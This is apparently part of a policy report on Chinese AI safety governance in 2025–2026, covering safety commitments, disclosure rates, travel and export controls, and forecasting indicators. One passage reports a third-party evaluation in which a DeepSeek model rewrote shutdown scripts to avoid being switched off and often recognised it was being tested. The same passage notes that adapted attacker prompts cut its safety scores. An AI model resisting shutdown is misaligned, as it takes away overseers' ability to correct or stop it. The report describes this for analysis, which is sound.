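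### What the companies promised and what they publish

In December 2024 an industry alliance linked to CAICT released safety commitments signed by 17 companies (16 by some accounts), including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangerous flaws and being open about what the models can do. In July 2025 CnAISDA presented a second version with slightly more on frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then China's best-known AI company, did not sign this version.

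Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those models had results by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

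A Concordia AI count, quoted in a Jewish World Review column, found that five of ten leading developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year, which sounds much better than SemiAnalysis's figure. The two are compatible, because a company that publishes results for one model in fifty counts as a success in Concordia's figure and almost a complete failure in SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis also included models released before the companies had made any commitments. Both counts leave out private tests, such as the self-assessments that companies send to the CAC, so they are good evidence that most companies have not been transparent but weak evidence that they don't test.

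Foreign companies have a mixed record too. AI Frontiers said compliance with similar promises made in Seoul was patchy worldwide, but added that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

DeepSeek missed the second round but later did more than many companies that signed. It paid Concordia AI to test one of its models and let it publish the results, with no right to veto them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. But the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails (the filters that a provider puts around a model), and in 12% with them. Attackers who adapted their prompts lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

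Concordia AI advises caution with the shutdown figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested, and it may behave better or worse when it thinks the situation is real. The assessment came out on 26 November, more than three months after this version was finished if "0813" in the model's name is a date, as it seems to be. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), within days of the assessment DeepSeek also published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Signing a joint pledge therefore seems to be a poor guide to which Chinese companies will act on it.

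The difference between 40% and 12% matters for the police bureaus that use DeepSeek models. A bureau that runs a model on its own computers doesn't get the provider's guardrails. Its engineers can add their own, but none of the rules in the table above requires them to.

### Two readings of the same year

Concordia AI and the Asia Society both published assessments of Chinese AI safety in July 2026 that at first seem to disagree. Concordia mostly documents growing activity. It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's newsletters also follow each new working group, benchmark and draft.

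In his account for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin writes that people close to China's regulators told him that in practice they define safety as security and control of information. He found that laboratories treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions pay it more attention. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* likewise describes Chinese experts and companies as preoccupied with filing, content rules, copyright and American chip controls.

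Concordia and Graylin disagree less than they seem to, because Concordia mainly records what researchers and standards bodies are working on, while Graylin asked what officials enforce. The pass marks for chatbots support him. But Framework 3.0 came out two months after his visit, and it says so much about models that resist shutdown that the CAC, which guided the document, very likely has some interest in the subject. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a good summary in May, saying that the government has raised the topic for discussion but hasn't decided its position.

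The China Media Project accuses Concordia AI of amplifying Chinese promises and wants outsiders to judge those promises by observable results. Concordia has interests of its own, since it belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety and DeepSeek has been a paying client. But its measurements are often unflattering. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, though part of the rise may come from a change in method, because it had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July.

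Chinese models have improved more in areas where regulators and customers press companies to block bad requests than they have on loss of control. If Chinese rules on loss of control were working, the models would probably have improved on that measure by now. This supports the Asia Society's view of what regulators have achieved so far, although most of the data comes from Concordia.

### Rules that mention the state

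Chinese rules sometimes limit state bodies. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court declared that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, and that judges may stop using it at any time. This is the clearest example in Chinese AI policy of a state institution restricting itself. It doesn't meet the self-binding test, because courts aren't security agencies and no court appears to have had to give up a system it wanted. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applies to state bodies, but they don't have to tell people that they are handling their data if doing so would interfere with official duties.

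The AI frameworks go less far. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes the first version as applying mainly to the private sector. In that version, TC260 advised government departments not to rely completely on AI for decisions and to keep the ability to switch back to people, but officials such as police chiefs would face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

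The ethics review measures of April 2026 may affect more of the state, because they cover universities and research institutes, many of which are state-owned and some of which work for the armed forces. The industry ministry and nine other bodies now require these institutions, as well as companies, to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. If a committee stopped a military project, that would be evidence of restraint. But the measures don't name the police or the army among the bodies that need committees, and a researcher's employer usually appoints the committee.

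Security agencies also help write the standards. The vice-chairs of TC260's working group include an official from a research institute of the police ministry and another from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. These officials could persuade their ministries to adopt the same tests for their own systems, but they are also well placed to stop others from imposing those tests on the ministries.

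In April 2026, legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a basic law on AI, with four articles restricting how the state may use it. The draft would ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance", but the police could continue any surveillance that Chinese law already allows. It has no official standing, and two articles in state media that month argued against passing a comprehensive AI law so soon.

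## State control over researchers, investment and model release

The filing rules govern what a company may offer the public inside China. Since early 2025, Beijing has also tried to control what leaves the country, including researchers, startups and models. Chinese firms lose money, staff goodwill and foreign partners because of these controls, so the policy is more than rhetoric. But a state may accept such losses to protect an advantage as well as to prevent harm. None of the controls passes the self-binding test, because they restrict companies and their employees, not the police or the army.

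| Measure | Date | Legal basis | Has the government confirmed it? | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings against travel to the US | Reported March 2025 | None published | No | Wider curbs followed in 2026 |
| Travel curbs at private AI firms | Reported May 2026 | None published; employers cite secrecy | No | Rules in force since 1 July restrict some technical work abroad |
| Clearance for US investment | Late April 2026 | None published | No | Officials were still discussing limits on investors in the summer |
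| Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | April 2026 | Security review of foreign investment | Yes | Manus has been independent again since August |
| Limits on foreign access to the best models | Talks reported July 2026 | Foreign trade law and technology export regulations, for the draft that followed | The draft, but not the talks | Draft list in October; exporters must already register |

Reports of the unconfirmed measures rely on unnamed sources. Several news organisations have reported similar travel restrictions, so these very probably exist, but their exact scope is uncertain.

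### Passports

On 1 March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling AI researchers and company leaders to avoid the United States. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province gave the warnings but did not formally ban travel, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. They feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that Washington would detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. They had some reason to fear detentions, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in 2018. Also in March 2025, DeepSeek staff began to hand in their passports.

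Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that China's travel curbs now covered founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Top researchers have to hand their passports to their employers, on the grounds that their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. It is often unclear whether the company or the government wants the passports handed over, and no court reviews the practice. The number of people affected could grow from a handful at DeepSeek to several thousand, which would make the curbs much harder to enforce.

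Part of this control now has a basis in published law. New rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, restrict sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad when these involve prohibited exports. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* treats the rules and the travel curbs as parts of one policy. However, the rules are much narrower than the curbs and would not obviously stop an engineer from taking a holiday in Japan.

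A safety-oriented state could also want to stop some trips abroad, such as those of a researcher who has discovered how to make a model design a pathogen, because that knowledge is dangerous in anybody's hands. Such a state would restrict people according to what they know and tell them what they could still discuss abroad. The reported curbs instead seem to depend on a person's employer and seniority, and none of the fears officials reportedly expressed in 2025 was about accidents or misuse.

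Informal controls also make the state's motive harder to check, because an unwritten instruction has no published threshold or exemption for outsiders to examine. Secrecy is quite a good way to keep engineers in China without alarming investors, but it is poorly suited to safety rules because companies need to know which work is dangerous.

### American money and the Manus order

In late April 2026, the NDRC and other agencies told ByteDance, Moonshot AI, StepFun and other leading developers not to take American money in their next funding rounds without prior clearance, according to The Next Web. No published rule followed immediately. Officials raised the possibility of new measures on who may fund AI startups at meetings with companies that summer, so they evidently did not consider the matter settled.

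The evidence on takeovers is much firmer. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. The startup behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and rebranded as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it on 29 December for about $2 billion.

Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks of the news of Meta's purchase of Manus. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete all data they had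 created since the day of the purchase. Manus is now independent under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

Beijing undid an American buyer's completed purchase of a company that had moved to Singapore. This is strong evidence that it can still intervene in firms with Chinese roots after they move abroad, and several startups are considering moving their legal registration back to the mainland.

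The order is weak evidence of concern about safety. Chinese criticism of the deal was about ownership. The Fudan Development Institute in Shanghai described the move to Singapore as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning roughly that the company had washed off its Chinese origins before selling itself. A safety regulator would have asked what Meta planned to do with an agent that acts on its own, and might have allowed the sale on condition that Meta kept certain safeguards. The accounts of the decision mention national security but don't mention anyone asking about Meta's plans for the agent. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes the order as a sign that Beijing now considers agents a strategically sensitive industry.

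### From the July talks to the October draft

On 8 July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open models, some of them unreleased, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The ministry did not respond to questions.

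Officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, and about Washington using it against China. Keeping Chinese models within the country would not prevent that, although it might prevent others from using Chinese models in the same way.

The result was the draft export list of 16 October. Chinese law sorts technologies into three groups: companies may not export those on the prohibited list, need a licence for those on the restricted list, and may freely export the rest if they register the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

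- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten

A model trained on data that the state classes as "important" would also need a licence, whatever its size, and one trained on "core" data could not be exported. Agents have their own thresholds, such as the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them, or to coordinate at least 60 agents at once.

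荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, assessed how this would affect the leading Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. In practice, only ERNIE 5.0 would face much restriction, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and Baidu has kept that model closed.

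*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) reports that future open model releases would get automatic licences under China's draft export controls. The draft also exempts access over the internet, so it mainly affects companies that want to sell a closed model's technology to a foreign buyer or install it on a foreign customer's servers.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, according to the official announcement (商务部, 2026). By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, which slightly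 overstates it because the interim rule requires a company to register, not to obtain a licence.

### Would a safety regulator have written this list?

Every one of these measures could serve either kind of state, but the two would want different things from it.

| Measure | A securitising state wants | A safety-oriented state wants |
|---|---|---|
| Travel curbs | To keep know-how at home and its experts out of a rival's reach | To keep dangerous details secret while safety researchers still travel |
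| Clearance for US investment | To deny a rival influence over its AI firms or a view inside them | To keep out any investor, Chinese or foreign, who would push a firm to skip tests |
| Takeover bans | To keep a useful technology and its engineers | A buyer who will maintain the safeguards |
| Limits on model access | To have the best models for itself | To keep a model that could cause mass harm from everyone until it has adequate safeguards |

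The commerce ministry's spokesperson defended the draft on safety grounds, saying that the AI entries would help to prevent misuse and ensure that AI always remained under human control. Xi mostly uses the phrase about human control in front of foreigners, but here a ministry used it to justify a rule that Chinese companies have to obey. An export licence gives the state more control over who has the technology, but it doesn't make a model any easier to correct or switch off.

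The thresholds are better suited to protecting an advantage than to safety, because they depend on a model's size and rank instead of the harm it could do. A model no longer meets the top-ten condition if a rival's better release pushes it to eleventh place, but it is still just as useful to an attacker. The spokesperson also promised to take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing harm.

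The draft's measure of size is crude, but regulators who care about safety use such measures too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Chinese figure. The important difference is that the EU then requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, whereas the Chinese draft requires the developer to ask permission to export it.

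Two entries in the draft name a dangerous ability. One would ban the export of technology that lets AI generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use such tools against infrastructure. This is a real safety concern, and a state that treats AI as a security matter would also share it. China's own intelligence services could still use both technologies under the draft.

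Equal treatment of domestic users would be better evidence that a restriction is meant for safety. A model too dangerous for a hospital in Kuala Lumpur to run on its own servers is also too dangerous for one in Chengdu. An export list can't regulate domestic use, so the absence of domestic limits from it proves little by itself. But the domestic filing tests don't cover these dangers either, so a Chinese user can get what a foreigner cannot. Legal experts at a roundtable in May proposed that the most sensitive frontier models either never be released to the public or be available only within China. They put both options in the same tier, although only the first would treat domestic and foreign users equally.

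The United States has also discriminated by nationality. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company shut both down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, which suggests that the controls were motivated by fear of misuse. Public accounts of the Chinese draft do not describe any restrictions that would be lifted if a model became safer.

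Neither concern about misuse nor concern about helping rivals explains well why the draft would license open releases automatically. Downloadable weights are the easiest form of release to misuse, and they give rivals the technology for free. A government worried about either would check open releases most carefully, but the draft makes them nearly the easiest thing to export. The most likely explanation is that Beijing values the influence that open models bring, and that Chinese companies had months to lobby. The state still gains something from the licensing process, because it learns of a release beforehand and can ask the company to wait.

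### Do Chinese researchers still attend foreign safety meetings?

Chinese researchers kept meeting foreign colleagues after the first travel warnings. In February 2025 Chinese scholars launched CnAISDA at the Paris AI summit. In late April, eight weeks after the Wall Street Journal's report, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences met foreign colleagues in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Company leaders were already more cautious. The Journal reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had turned down an invitation to Paris, though he rarely appears in public anyway.

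There is much less evidence for the period since May 2026. The Next Web expects the passport rule to complicate international collaboration, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs sees a loss of openness, but neither names a safety meeting that a Chinese researcher missed. Attendance may have fallen without being reported, since a researcher whose employer keeps their passport has little reason to complain to a journalist.

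The harm probably falls unevenly, because curbs on private firms mainly target the engineers who train the models, rather than the university scholars and policy specialists who make up much of the Chinese presence at safety meetings. A scholar can discuss loss of control in general, but only someone from the company can explain why its model rewrote a shutdown script and what the company tried in response. Foreigners can still meet these engineers in China, as they did at the World AI Conference in July, but the Chinese government decides who attends.

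The October draft restricts scientific exchange somewhat less than the travel curbs do. Joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences. Foreign testers could examine a restricted model over the internet without a licence. If they needed a closed model's weights, for example to look for internal signs of deception, the developer would probably have to apply for a licence and rely on officials to count the test as joint research. An explicit exemption for safety testing would remove this doubt, with little downside for Beijing.

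The spokesperson also promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This rewards countries for joining a Chinese-led institution, but membership does not indicate how safely a country will use the exports.

Cybersecurity may suffer most. The outbound investment rules restrict technical guidance and training abroad that involve prohibited exports, and the proposed list of prohibited exports includes AI-generated malware. If the final list keeps that entry, a Chinese specialist might need legal advice before showing foreign defenders how such malware works. But a government that wants an emergency channel for AI incidents needs its specialists to be able to discuss such malware with their foreign counterparts.

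### Openness is not safety

The Chinese government allowed the model releases of 2026, which it would not have done if it were determined to keep the country's best AI at home. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba released an open version of Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek published the full weights of V4-Pro under a licence that lets almost anyone use, change or sell the model. Releases continued after the October draft, with DeepSeek and MiniMax both releasing models within a week.

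According to Xinhua's summary, Xi also praised openness in his Shanghai speech, nine days after Reuters reported that his ministries were discussing limits. The praise commits him to nothing and has an obvious purpose, because Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its vision of global governance, as *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) points out. The releases themselves are better evidence, since a state intent on strict control would have stopped at least some of them.

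Releases of model weights are evidence against strict state control, but they don't show that the state is careful. A government might allow a release because it had tested the model thoroughly or because it had never thought about the danger. If testers discover a year later that the model helps people attack power stations, the company can correct its own service but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

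Defenders of open models reply that openness is a safety measure. 玉渊谭天 argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so open weights let universities, small teams and other governments look for faults that only the developer could otherwise find. This is a good argument, and foreign researchers do learn a lot from Chinese models this way. But finding a fault is only useful if somebody can act on it, and most Chinese developers publish no safety results when they release a model. Testing open-weight models is most useful before release.

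Public releases also give no information about the models that companies or the state keep back. The summer's talks covered unreleased systems. A laboratory could keep publishing good models while reserving better ones for the police or the army, and to observers abroad this would look like continued openness.

If a developer delayed a release because its model failed a safety test, that would be much stronger evidence of caution than another open model. DeepSeek's stricter release policy, published in late November, could lead to such a delay, although this would show caution by a company and not yet by the state.

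## Which observable indicators would tell the two apart

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed the open release of GLM-5.3, citing safety. Z.ai says the model rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. A Concordia AI researcher cited in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

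An event like this is a useful indicator of state policy if outsiders can see it, it is hard to fake, it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and forecasters decided beforehand what would count. Outsiders could see Z.ai's delay, but it does poorly on the other three criteria. Calling a model too dangerous to give away also advertises it, so a company has a reason to say this even if it isn't true. Z.ai would probably have made the same choice whether or not the Chinese police will ever face limits on AI. And nobody had settled in advance how long a delay must last or whether a company's own decision counts, so sceptics can dismiss a case that optimists cite as evidence.

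Many of the developments analysts watch would also fail to tell the two apart. After the World AI Conference in July, Asia Society listed developments to follow over the next 90 days, including the first work programme of the World AI Cooperation Organization and any removals from American sanctions lists. A securitising state would also want its new organisation to be busy and its companies off the lists, so these developments would not help to show whether Beijing will restrict its own agencies, though they are worth watching for anyone who follows diplomacy and trade.

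### Nine indicators

The indicators below help distinguish between two hypotheses. The first is that safety rules will come to bind China's police, intelligence services or army. The second is that those agencies will stay exempt, which includes the case where China is strict with companies but lenient with its police. The percentages are rough estimates of how likely each event is to happen and become public by the end of 2028.

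| Indicator | Where to look | If rules will bind them | If they stay exempt | Likelihood ratio and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier testing body with its own budget and a veto over releases | State Council notices, ministry budgets | 40% | 20% | 2, because a securitising state also wants to know what private models can do |
| A regulator delays or withdraws a model over a non-political hazard | CAC notices, company release notes | 50% | 25% | 2, because a terrorist with a pathogen threatens either kind of state |
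| Published incident reports that include government systems | The national cyber emergency team, TC260 | 20% | 5% | 4, because the reports embarrass agencies that could have kept quiet |
| A safety rule that covers police or military users | Scope clauses, the State Council gazette | 30% | 5% | 6, because a securitising state would do this only on paper |
| A security agency gives up an AI system for safety reasons | Procurement notices, police and army newspapers | 16% | 2% | 8, because the agency loses something it wanted |
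| A written military AI text with definitions | Foreign and defence ministry websites | 30% | 15% | 2, because negotiators can choose definitions that spare every planned weapon |
| Joint testing with foreign evaluators | Announcements by CnAISDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and foreign institutes | 45% | 30% | 1.5, because it brings prestige and know-how at little cost |
| Broad classification of leading laboratories' work | Secrecy rules, travel rules, a fall in papers and releases | 20% | 40% | 0.5, because secrecy protects a lead, though some results are dangerous enough to deserve it |
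| AI oversight moves under the police or state security | Reorganisation plans, signatures on new rules | 15% | 25% | 0.6, because these agencies would be supervising themselves |

If China's police and army eventually face real limits on their use of AI, there is perhaps a 30% chance that a published rule will cover them by 2028, since Chinese laws take years and the army may keep its own rules secret. If they stay exempt, there is perhaps a 5% chance of a rule that mentions them but lets their chiefs waive it. That gives a ratio of about 6. Another forecaster could reasonably halve or double most of these ratios. The order of the indicators is more reliable than the numbers, with events that burden a security agency at the top and events that burden only companies near 1.

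An event's details can raise its ranking. For example, the ratio for a testing body's veto would rise to perhaps 5 if the veto also covered the version of a model that a supplier builds for the police.

| Indicator | Main false positive | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | A body that can only recommend, or that vetoes only forbidden answers | None; CnAISDA is a network that does not test models |
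| Model held back | A company that blames safety for a late product | Z.ai's own decision, and no known order from a regulator |
| Incident reports | Reports that cover only companies or foreign models | A guide to grading incidents and some public warnings, but no known reports on government systems |
| Rule for police or army | A rule with easy waivers, or a ban on something no agency wanted | None known |
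| Agency gives up a system | A cancellation over money, corruption or a supplier's loyalty | None known |
| Military text | Definitions as narrow as China's five conditions for autonomous weapons | Bessent's spoken account, with no published text |
| Joint testing | A joint test of a model that anybody can download | No official test known |
| Classification | Secrecy that covers only real hazards, such as pathogen designs | Partial: travel curbs exist, but open releases continue |
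| Security agencies in charge | A Party security body that gets the job because it outranks the police | No, although police and intelligence experts help write standards |

A false positive on classification or on oversight by security agencies means mistaking a careful state for a securitising one. The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a Party commission on national security might be the only civilian body with the rank to restrain the police but might also be the least inclined to do so. A forecaster would have to look at what the commission did in its first year.

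The AI talks with Washington give an early hint about who is in charge. Before they began, Asia Society argued that where each government placed the talks would show how it understood the problem. In 2024 China sent the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania to the only previous round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that this time the commerce ministry announced the dialogue, which took place within the eighth round of trade consultations. Beijing therefore seems to be treating AI diplomacy as an economic matter, and the security ministries have not taken it over. Asia Society also planned to watch whether Zeng Yi, a scientist who works on catastrophic risks, would join the Chinese team.

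Classification is also hard to interpret because the recent evidence is mixed. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the offence that officials discussed in July for leaks of model technology would fall under the National Security Law of 2015. But laboratory leaders told Asia Society's visitors, also in July, that they felt no government pressure to close their models. The state also has less conspicuous ways than classification to learn about a laboratory's work. It now owns part of DeepSeek, for example, and a shareholder can learn a good deal about what a company is doing.

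A forecaster would learn much more about the PLA from a military text that set out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks, because officers would have to do something differently. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (Concordia AI, 2026) reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed adding such procedures to the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Sun also proposed bringing in other nuclear powers. Getting Russia, Britain and France to repeat the statement would be good diplomacy, but a forecaster would learn little about the PLA from it.

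### Three signals or one decision

To combine indicators, it is easiest to work in odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Three independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the odds from 0.43 to 0.43 × 27 = 11.6, a probability of 92%.

Suppose that the Politburo decides at a single meeting to build a safety regime for companies. Within a year the country has a testing body, the body publishes incident reports, and a regulator uses its findings to hold back a model. Once the Politburo had decided, all three were nearly certain under either hypothesis, so the forecaster should count them as one success and multiply the odds by 3 only once. The odds become 1.29 and the probability 56%.

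Most real cases fall somewhere between 56% and 92%. The correct ratio for a second indicator B, after a first indicator A has already occurred, is

P(B | A, agencies bound) ÷ P(B | A, agencies exempt)

Suppose the incident reports have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 given that the testing body exists, and the held-back model has a ratio of 1.2 given that both exist. Multiplying these by the original 3 gives 5.4, which raises the forecast to 70%.

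Forecasters can also count the same unfavorable evidence more than once. China's travel curbs, its clearance rule for American investment and its draft export list all came within about six months, and all probably reflect one decision to guard the country's technology. If each had a likelihood ratio of 0.5, a forecaster who treated them as independent would lower a 30% estimate to 5%. Treating them as one piece of evidence would lower it to 18%.

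A rough check for dependence between two events is to ask whether someone who knew about the first would have been surprised by the second, and whether a different institution had to agree to it. After a new CAC rule, an order from the Central Military Commission would add more evidence than a second CAC rule would. The order and the rule would still not be fully independent, because Xi leads both the Party and the Commission.

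### What silence is worth

If nothing happens for two years, the forecast should fall, but by how much depends on whether anybody outside would have known. Let a be the probability that an event occurs if rules will bind the agencies, b the probability that it occurs if they stay exempt, and d the probability that an event which does occur becomes public. The likelihood ratio of hearing nothing is

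(1 − a × d) ÷ (1 − b × d)

One example is an agency giving up an AI system for safety reasons, where a is 50% and b is 10%. These figures are higher than those in the table because they include events that stay secret.

| Agency | Chance that outsiders would hear of it | Ratio of silence | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city health bureau | 90% | 0.60 | 21% |
| A military laboratory | 10% | 0.96 | 29% |

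Two years of silence from the health bureau are real evidence, but the same silence from the laboratory is almost no evidence. A forecaster who waits for the PLA to announce restraint will therefore keep roughly the same forecast for a long time, and will be right to do so. City police bureaus are more useful to watch. Their silence is stronger evidence than the laboratory's but weaker than the health bureau's, since they publish tenders and like to advertise their technology.

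Classification lowers d for everything else. If laboratories' work became secret, outsiders would hear less about failed tests and delayed models, so silence about them would lose most of its value as evidence. The same applies to the United States. In June 2026 American officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main model-testing body, to pause publication of its evaluations, and the new American tests for dangerous cyber abilities are classified, according to Asia Society. Comparisons of the two countries should adjust for secrecy in the same way for both.

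A ministry that publishes its successes and hides its failures will produce reassuring reports whether or not its systems are safe. Incident reports are therefore useful evidence only if some of them describe failures that the ministry would rather have hidden.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts about a comprehensive AI law have the longest record, and it is poor. The State Council's 2023 plan led lawyers to expect a law, and the council listed the draft again in 2024. In 2025 it promised only general work on legislation for AI's "healthy development". No official draft has appeared. Scholars have written several drafts since 2023, and Concordia AI reported on more in October 2026, so people who read only the headlines could have thought more than once that the law had arrived.

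The legislature added the AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, so someone who had predicted "national legislation on AI by 2026" could claim to have been right. AI Safety in China interpreted the addition as a sign of continued attention.

| Forecast | Made | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive AI law is on the way | 2023 | No official draft | Wrong so far |
| US–China AI talks could start within four to eight weeks | May 2026 | First dialogue in September | Right, but about two months late |
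| Chinese open models are not about to disappear | Summer 2026 | Open releases continue, and the draft export rules would license them automatically | Right so far |
| People will soon be unable to download China's strongest models freely | 2026 | The same | Unresolved, with the evidence against it |
| Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety | Before a Trump–Xi summit | A dialogue and an incident channel, with few details | Impossible to score |
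| The next round of talks will take place in November | September 2026 | No mention in China's Shenzhen readout | Unclear |

Bessent gave the estimate of four to eight weeks, and Concordia AI noted at the time that China had not confirmed it. He was right that the talks would happen. Chinese and American officials both tend to announce dates that depend on the other side, so a forecaster should usually expect later dates than the ones announced.

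The less dramatic forecasts were more accurate. While the commerce ministry was still consulting companies, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration to keeping the best future models in China, and advised readers not to expect open models to disappear. For open models, the October draft was close to the lightest of these options. In July, Asia Society had offered three explanations for why laboratory leaders knew of no pressure to close their models: the leaders had not been told, officials disagreed, or the restriction was narrower than people feared. The draft supports the third explanation.

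Asia Society's Alvin Graylin also expected that proposals about loss of control would make no progress with Chinese regulators, and that proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists would do better. His prediction has been only partly correct. The September agreement mentions risks and incidents in general terms, but in the same month TC260's new framework discussed models that resist shutdown, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called for safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

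McGuire's prediction about good faith in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* may be right, but he and his critics could each interpret the same talks as supporting their view. To make the prediction testable, he would have needed to name something that Beijing would refuse, such as a definition of an AI incident.

Six forecasts are a small sample, and these are the ones that happened to attract attention. Hardly any came with a probability, so nobody can score them properly. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. No official draft AI law appeared by the end of 2024, so a forecaster who had given it an 80% chance would have scored 0.64, and one who had given it a 20% chance would have scored 0.04.

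### Four questions with resolution rules

Better-worded forecasting questions would have prevented several of these disputes. On the last day of the September summit, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). A day later, both governments announced that they would set up an incident channel (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported an agreement that the Chinese readout does not describe in those terms. Questions about summits should therefore resolve some weeks after the meeting, based on published official texts.

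| Question | Deadline | Resolves yes if | Does not count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China publish a text agreed with the US on human involvement in military AI, beyond nuclear launch decisions? | 31 January 2027 | The foreign ministry, defence ministry or Xinhua publishes it | Officials' remarks, or a general sentence on human control | 10% |
| Will the legislature publish an official draft of a general AI law? | 31 December 2027 | The draft is on the National People's Congress website for comment | Scholars' drafts, or amendments to other laws | 29% |
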